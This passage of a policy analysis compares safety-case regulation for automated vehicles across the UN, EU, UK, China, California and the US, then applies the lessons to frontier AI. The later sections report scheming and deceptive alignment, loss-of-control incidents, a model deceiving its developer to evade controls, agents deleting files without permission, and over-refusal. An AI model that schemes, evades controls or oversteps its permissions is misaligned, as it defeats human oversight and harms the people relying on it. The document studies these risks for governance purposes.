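These tests are a good check on whether the company has reported its results honestly, but a weaker check on what it has overlooked. If no one at the company thought of a power cable hanging across a street, the safety case won't include one, and an assessor who takes scenarios from the safety case won't test for one. A virtual test could also have the same gaps as the simulator. At least some confirmatory tests should therefore use real objects on a track, in scenarios suggested by accident investigators or drawn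 from other companies' recalls.

Assessors will also need help with the text of R185. A British paper from September, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements that lack assessment instructions and instructions that match no requirement. The same month, a UN working party adopted a non-binding guidance document that covers matters such as simulator credibility. The World Forum is due to consider a revised version for final adoption in 2027.

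### The EU and Britain

The EU already has its own law for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426. It has amended the law since 2022, and the consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026. According to the preamble, an ADS is so complex that tests alone are not enough, so the EU also requires documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. Much like R185, the regulation covers safety management, virtual testing tools and reports on vehicles in use. Inside Global Tech expected the EU to add R185 to its type-approval rules soon after R185 was adopted.

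Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government decides whether to authorise a vehicle as able to drive itself safely and legally. The Act requires a statement of safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It leaves regulations to set the details of what companies must submit.

Under the Act, giving the authorities false safety-relevant information, or withholding safety-relevant information from them, can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. The offence is meant to deter conduct like that of Cruise, which filed a report that left out the dragging of a pedestrian. It does less about mistakes that the company has not noticed.

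### China's mandatory standard

China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) notes that the standard excludes automated parking.

SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, an account from the European standards bodies' office in China, describes three checks under the standard. Reviewers examine the company's ability to manage safety, audit its safety dossier, and have a third party test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on the road. The automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology will enforce the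 standard through type approval.

China requires outside testing in scenarios that reflect Chinese traffic, which makes regulators less dependent on the company's own evidence. But companies can train for a standard set of scenarios, and a student model trained heavily on them may be no better at handling others. Auditing the dossier therefore remains important.

A proposed revision of China's road traffic law would require manufacturers to pass an additional test, for compliance with traffic rules, before selling an automated vehicle. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), the draft also makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations while the ADS is driving. A company that blames something other than the ADS would have to prove it. Under such a rule, Waymo would have had to account for each school bus violation in Austin, including those that its recall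 did not explain.

### California's safety case

California made safety cases mandatory in April 2026. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), American companies had until then mostly published voluntary safety self-assessments, high-level descriptions that NHTSA neither approved nor commented on. The California DMV will evaluate the new safety cases itself, may bring in outside experts, and can reject an application it finds insufficient.

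The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires an applicant for commercial service to file "a comprehensive description of a safety case", supported by a description of the evidence. The evidence must cover faults, the safety of the intended functionality, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. The applicant must also address a list of core safety topics, 14 by Covington's count, or justify leaving one out.

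Because companies must file only a "description", one could report that its student model passed 98% of tests near schools without handing over the tests the model failed. The DMV can request more information, but its staff or their outside experts have to know what to ask for.

Companies objected that the requirement was broader than the usual definition of a safety case, such as the one in UL 4600. The DMV rejected the objection. Kodiak had complained about the reporting rules, but it said in Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* that the regulations as a whole provided regulatory clarity while maintaining oversight.

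California also requires companies to test for a minimum distance with a safety driver and then for the same distance without one. The minimum for each stage is 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A robotaxi company therefore needs at least 100,000 miles before it can offer a driverless commercial service, and a truck company needs at least a million, including 200,000 in California.

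These distances are long enough to reveal a poor system but too short to establish that a good one is safe. At the human crash rate in Waymo's benchmark, drivers would have about 0.4 injury crashes in 100,000 miles, so driving that far without an injury crash is very little evidence that a robotaxi is safe. For rarer and more serious crashes, the DMV has to rely on the argument in the safety case.

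The legal test for commercial service is again "unreasonable risk", which the regulations do not define. The DMV can therefore judge each case on its merits, but an applicant cannot know in advance how much evidence is enough. Short of revoking a permit, the DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet or restrict where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, much as Waymo's Safety Board does.

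### No federal safety case in the United States

No federal rule requires a company to file a safety case before it puts a driverless car on American roads. NHTSA relies on the manufacturer's own certification, then on defect investigations, recalls and crash reports once the car is in use.

American law makes the UN approach awkward to adopt. Federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective so that manufacturers can test their own products and certify the results, and the UN criterion "free of unreasonable risk" is neither. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn the UN text into federal regulation, although the text may influence what American regulators consider good evidence.

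NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. It opened the project on 31 July 2026 and will take comments for a year. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October NHTSA told the UN working group it would release drafts chapter by chapter. The proposed chapters include safety cases and safety management systems. Others cover work zones, remote assistance and what a vehicle does after a crash, areas where several of the failures described in the previous section occurred. Good guidance could help careful companies find such problems earlier, but no company would have to follow it.

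The SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the current mix of state rules with a federal framework, according to Sidley. According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, the bill is meant to speed up deployment through federal safety standards. Under a single national framework, companies would not have to prepare different files for different states. But if it displaced California's rules without requiring an equally thorough review, the country would lose its most demanding safety-case requirement.

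Consumer Reports wants any federal system to include independent assessment, either by NHTSA or by outside experts. Otherwise, it warns, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its system is safe enough. This is a serious objection to any law that only requires a company to keep a safety case on file. Waymo's own reviewers approved the release whose cars later drove past school buses, so internal review can fail even at a company with an elaborate process. An outside reviewer might also have missed the fault, but would have had no stake in the launch date.

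The group also asks that crash reports include the miles driven and any use of remote assistance. Reporting remote assistance would have mattered in the Austin case that involved a remote agent.

### What the public can see

None of these regimes appears to require a company to publish its safety case. Type-approval files are normally confidential. California must give public notice before it grants a permit for commercial service, but giving notice does not mean publishing the evidence. When companies raised concerns about showing their files to outside experts, the DMV replied that contracts would keep the files confidential.

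Companies have some good reasons to keep a full safety case secret, since it might reveal how to attack the car or give a competitor the results of years of testing. These reasons apply more to some parts than to others. A company could publish its main claims, its targets, its results against them and the known limits of its evidence, while keeping the attack analysis private. Waymo already publishes its release criteria, but not its targets.

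### Does the review reach the teacher?

Most of these rules are written for the system in the vehicle, not for the large model that trained it (the teacher), which may belong to another company. The table shows the most likely way a regulator could ask about the teacher and what could prompt a second review. Some entries are inferences from rules that do not mention distillation.

| Regime | Who examines the safety case | Possible route to the teacher | What could prompt a new review |
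|---|---|---|---|
| R185 and EU type approval | Type-approval authority | Audit of how the company develops its software | A change to what the authority approved |
| China | Official reviewers, plus third-party testers | Review of the company's safety management | A software update that affects the approved system |
| California | DMV, sometimes with outside experts | The section on artificial intelligence safety | Any of seven listed changes |
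| Britain | Government, under regulations made through the Act | Depends on those regulations | Depends on those regulations |
| US federal rules | No one routinely | A defect investigation | A suspected defect |

California's rules give regulators the most explicit basis for asking about a teacher model, because applicants must address the safety of artificial intelligence in line with "relevant standards and best practices". The obvious standard is ISO/PAS 8800, but as explained earlier, it is unclear how it applies to a teacher. A company could therefore submit a thorough account of its student and only a sentence about the teacher. The DMV could prevent this by stating that applicants must identify any teacher model, describe what is known about its training data, and list the faults they tested for in the student.

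A carmaker may be unable to supply all of that. A British paper on R185 considers whether an authority could approve an ADS separately from the vehicle, so that a supplier whose system goes into several cars would not face the same assessment each time. GlobalAutoRegs' summary lists the drawbacks, including suppliers that withhold information and doubt about who is legally responsible. Both problems would be worse for a teacher model, which is not part of the car. Even if the ADS were approved separately, the training data would still be held by a company other than the ADS supplier.

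Regulators have started to discuss learned drivers specifically. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group examine end-to-end systems. In its paper, Japan said it is difficult to see how such a system makes decisions, to reproduce its behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. Japan wants the group to agree on the issues, then consider special requirements, then amend the rules.

Seven parties, including China, the EU and the United States, asked in November for a mandate to amend both UN texts. Their plan calls for the first draft amendments by January 2028 and the last by January 2029, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. NVIDIA expected cars with distilled Alpamayo models by early 2027, so they may be on sale for a year or more before the UN rules deal directly with end-to-end models.

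China may act sooner. On 10 November 2026, a standards committee there published six draft guidance documents on AI in vehicles, including separate documents on developing end-to-end models, testing them and assessing their risks. If adopted, the documents would be recommendations, but auditors could use them when reviewing a safety dossier.

### When a retrained student needs another review

In California, a company with a permit needs an amendment before it makes any of seven kinds of change. The amendment requires an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks. According to Covington, the seven include changes to the level of automation and to the days of operation. Both concern what the permit allows the car to do. If none of the seven covers retraining, a company could replace the model that drives its robotaxis without a new review.

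Requiring a review only when a company wants to operate on new streets or at new hours would be a mistake, because such a review would not have examined the software release behind Waymo's school bus recall.

Type approval is stricter in principle, because a manufacturer must notify the authority when it changes anything the approval covers. Deciding which updates count is difficult. A student model with one retrained component might drive almost identically or lose a rare skill, and nobody can tell which from the size of the software change.

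Reviewing every update in full would be impractical. XPeng's cloud system reportedly produces a new iteration every five days, and a regulator could not read a safety case, run track tests and reach a decision in that time. Delay also reduces safety when the update fixes a dangerous fault. After the school bus violations began, a mandatory wait of several months for a fix would have meant either leaving the faulty software in use or taking the cars off the road.

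The Netherlands' October paper proposes an "AI management system", under which authorities would check how a company handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors the results. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, model updates would then not need re-approval. An audit of data and model development could also cover the teacher model, which is a clear advantage over the present rules. But authorities would check the company's procedures instead of the new student model. As with TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's safety case programme, a company could pass while a particular release was unsafe.

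An authority could combine the two approaches. At the first approval, it would agree with the company on the tests that every new student model must pass and the changes that always require a new review, such as a new teacher model, a new source of training data or a redesigned validation layer. For routine retraining, the company would file the results before release, including every type of scene in which the new student model did worse than the old one. The authority could then let most updates through within days and stop any update whose results had changed in, for example, scenes near school buses.

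## What this suggests for general-purpose AI

A carmaker and an authority can agree in advance on many of the scenes a new student model has to handle, because the ODD limits where the car will drive. General-purpose AI models write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, so nobody can list everything people will ask of them. Developers and governments have nevertheless started to adopt safety cases for the most capable of these models, known as frontier AI.

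### From the first sketches to York's BIG argument

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) names two 2024 papers, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, as early work on safety cases for general-purpose AI. Both groups justified the idea by pointing to industries that already used safety cases. Buhl and colleagues listed nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles.

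Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) lists sixteen arguments that a developer could combine. It rates each on how soon a developer could make it, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. Monitoring, testbeds and externalised reasoning (having a model write out its reasoning where people can check it) scored highest, but no argument got full marks on all three criteria.

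The UK's AI Security Institute set a research agenda on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers built on Clymer and colleagues' framework, for example by writing a template for arguing that a model lacks the skill to carry out serious cyberattacks. Such an argument can quickly become outdated. By July 2026, Congress had a bill responding to a hack by a rogue OpenAI model (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

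Other proposals don't depend on the model being weak. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) builds on a training method in which AI systems argue against each other so a judge can spot false claims more easily. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) provides reusable templates, including some for models that change after release and for tests without a known right answer. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage dangerous capabilities.

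Feakins and colleagues object that most of this work deals only with the decision to release a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout its design, not because the test planes didn't crash. For a language model, such choices would include whether to remove material about weapons from the training data. The same objection applies to a safety case that relies only on tests of a finished student model.

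They also found a published argument that went from test evidence to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no reasoning in between. A reader cannot tell why passing the tests should rule out an attack nobody has thought of.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the University of York's alternative, a "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument that covers the whole system and not just the model. It also addresses ethical questions throughout the system's life. For example, if a hospital used a language model to summarise patients' records, the safety case would cover the model, the software around it, the doctors who check the summaries, and the patients who could be harmed by mistakes. Using the model only for this task gives it something like an ODD, which makes the argument manageable.

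The hospital would still need evidence about the model itself. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that customers would benefit from a safety case for the general-purpose component, but that frontier developers do not currently provide one. A carmaker that distils from another company's teacher model is in much the same position.

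Developers publish system cards, which report a model's test results and known risks. A hospital that uses a smaller model distilled from a larger one needs to know which of the two produced each result in the card. The larger model's good results may not carry over to the smaller one, as with distilled driving models.

### Where driving and general-purpose AI differ

| What helps a robotaxi's safety case | Robotaxis | General-purpose AI |
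|---|---|---|
| Bounded domain | The ODD limits roads, speeds and weather | Only where a customer restricts the model to a particular job |
| Count of exposure | Miles | Partial: conversations and tasks, which vary enormously in risk |
| Human benchmark | Crash rates of human drivers | Partial: available for work that people also do, but not for catastrophes |
| Visible harm | Crashes leave damage and injuries | Partial: a flaw in AI-written software can stay hidden for years |
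| Compulsory incident reports | Federal order since 2021 | Laws in three states, with federal bills pending |
| Staged release | A few cars, mileage caps, a narrow ODD | Possible on the developer's own servers, but not after it publishes the weights |
| Little deliberate misuse | Mostly true, though a cyberattack could affect a whole fleet | No: some users try to cause harm |

The three states are California, New York and Illinois. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes their laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

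Misuse is probably the largest difference between self-driving cars and general-purpose AI. A robotaxi company can weight each type of scene by how often its cars meet it, because pedestrians and lorry drivers do not search for the scenes the car handles worst, whereas attackers look for wordings that make a chatbot fail. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in all but one in 10,000 wordings. An ordinary user who tries once will almost certainly get a refusal, but a program that tries 10,000 random wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then publish that wording, which will work almost every time someone copies it.

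Staged release also offers less protection for general-purpose AI than for self-driving cars. A parked robotaxi can't hit anyone, but an AI model may cause harm while its developer is testing it or using it internally. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told the US Senate in a letter that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. A safety case for a general-purpose model therefore has to start before public release.

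Human benchmarks work for some ordinary tasks. A company could compare the security flaws in AI-written code with those in code its own programmers wrote for similar tasks. There is no comparable human rate against which to judge the risk of an AI system escaping its developer's control. To assess whether a model helps with building a weapon, developers need to compare what a malicious person can do with and without the model, and they can safely test only parts of that.

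### Can a safety case cover a catastrophe?

Supporters of safety cases reply that the method never depended on a crash rate. Developers fit the argument to the system, so they can use different evidence where they cannot count harm. Feakins and colleagues illustrate this with two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims but doesn't. For each hazard, they set out controls during development, at release and afterwards, and attach evidence to every control.

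They also see parallels with established practice. Car engineers assign integrity levels to components according to the risk, and AI developers have defined capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards. Integrity levels usually rest on industry standards, whereas the AI levels come from voluntary commitments that companies can change.

Sceptics can answer that driving is a poor model for general-purpose AI because its harms are frequent enough to count. By the 3/N rule, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that an AI system causes less than one per century. Nobody would run that test, and the system would change long before it ended. Barrett and colleagues describe a "massive increase in rigour and evidence" from everyday reliability to the very high reliability of aviation.

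This objection is strong, but it exaggerates the contrast. Even Waymo has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and the argument that it prevents deaths relies on the link between deaths and serious injuries.

A safety case for general-purpose AI would need a similar estimate of how often minor incidents lead to catastrophes. If one loss of control in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, a developer that wanted less than one catastrophe a century would have to keep losses of control below 10 a year. About 110 days without one would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the rate is below that limit. But if one in 10 led to a catastrophe, the same 110 days would be compatible with a catastrophe every year. There is no accident record from which to estimate the true proportion, and it may change as models become more capable.

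Test results have a similar gap. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which a training method reduced scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. This is useful evidence that the method works in the tests, but the figures don't measure how often scheming occurs in ordinary use, because testers choose situations likely to provoke it. As with importance sampling for cars, a developer could convert the result into a rate for ordinary use only if it knew how often such situations arise.

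Ordinary risk calculations are also hard to apply to human extinction. Feakins and colleagues point out that its severity seems infinite, so even a tiny probability would outweigh everything else. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Almost no cost is grossly disproportionate when extinction is at stake, so the principle gives less guidance on when to stop than it does for an ordinary hazard like a leaking valve.

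The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries instead that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. The confirmation bias behind the Nimrod's safety case supports his worry. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing what engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already taken. Their definition is right, but developers may not follow it. A practical test is whether a developer has ever delayed or changed a model because its safety case failed.

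Safety cases are therefore easiest to defend for a limited use, such as the hospital's summaries, where people can observe the harms. For catastrophic risks, they can organise the evidence and show where it is lacking, but a claim that such a risk is acceptably low would still rest mainly on expert judgement.

### Which practices carry over

The simplest practice to copy is testing the model that people will actually use. In their study of language models in cars, Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that further training on apparently harmless data can have unintended effects on a model. A developer that shrinks a model, retrains it or gives it access to new tools should therefore repeat the safety tests on the result. Customers who fine-tune the model themselves also have to repeat the tests, because the developer never saw their version.

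Keeping tests and graders independent matters at least as much for general-purpose AI as for driving, because language models often share each other's errors. It is also harder without physical outcomes, such as crashes, to check the grades against. Developers can make more use of outcomes outside the model's control. For a coding agent, these might include server logs that the agent cannot edit and tests it has never seen.

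The same concern applies to safeguards. Many are written instructions to the model. According to Feakins and colleagues, some researchers have likened this to "a fox guarding the henhouse". The instructions can reduce unwanted behaviour, but they work only if the model follows them, so a safety case should not count them as a separate barrier. Filtering a teacher model's outputs is also an incomplete barrier, because hidden traits have passed between language models through data unrelated to those traits.

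Incident counts should be reported with a denominator, just as crash counts are reported with miles driven. Suppose a developer reports that its agents deleted files without permission 12 times in a month. That is one incident per 1,000 tasks if the agents carried out 12,000 tasks, and one per 10 million if they carried out 120 million. The denominator should include only tasks in which the agent could delete files, much as school bus violations should be compared with the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered.

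With a good denominator, a developer can also check whether a fix worked. If an agent had leaked confidential data in 12 of 100,000 relevant tasks, the developer would need about 250,000 relevant tasks without a leak after the fix to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen by at least 90%. A large developer could reach that number quickly. It should also test new variants of the original failure. Waymo's school bus recall addressed one software fault, and violations continued afterwards. The count is less informative when an attacker caused the failure, since attackers may have switched to another method.

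Refusal rates can mislead, much like the disengagement reports that California decided to stop collecting. If one model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and 30% of harmless questions on the same subjects, while another refuses 97% and 2%, the first may look safer only because it refuses anything that sounds alarming. Refusing can even be the dangerous choice, as when a model refused a driver's request to stop the car. Developers should still report how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but alongside how often it refuses harmless ones and what it did when it didn't refuse.

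### The bills before Congress

American lawmakers have moved quickly from general proposals to detailed ones. A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July 2026 its rules for frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill's requirements vary with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

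*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that Congress had by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or external use |
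| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government must approve a model before its release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI draft comes closest to covering a model's whole life cycle. It would apply to models that a company uses only internally, let the government require human oversight of AI development and limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

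The SAFE AI outline would require a safety framework, which describes how a company manages risk in general. A safety case has to argue that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. A company could therefore follow its framework faithfully and still release a model with weak evidence of safety. The government's evaluators could address this by asking for the safety argument as well as the test results.

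The bills also differ from driving rules in what counts as an incident. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the July version covered theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. That version also covered a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happened outside a planned test and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most of these events can happen without injuring anyone, which is an advantage over crash reports because a regulator of catastrophic risks has to learn from near misses. To calculate incident rates from these reports, the regulator would also need to know how much companies use each model and with what access.

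A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to preserve forensic records of incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. These records could serve the same purpose as the sensor data that NHTSA requested from Waymo if they include the exact model version and everything the model had access to.

Whereas a safety case requires a company to show that its system is safe, Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October, would require the government to show that a model is dangerous. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic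 said it would rewrite part of the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under such a test, poor evidence would favour release, because the government would struggle to prove the danger.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act prefer outside verifiers because the technology changes faster than the law. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which backs the bill, called for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. This accountability works better for common harms than for catastrophes, because a careless verifier could go years without a disaster. Verifiers who compete for developers' business also have a reason to be lenient.

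The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a private market for such assessments would have to be built from scratch. It suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers. But a required check before release would be only as strong as the staff and tools of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that would run it.

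Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues report an earlier deadline from a White House body called the SI Force, which has told developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Frontier AI has no established industry standard comparable to ISO 26262, so the first auditors will have to work out with each company what to examine and how much evidence is enough.
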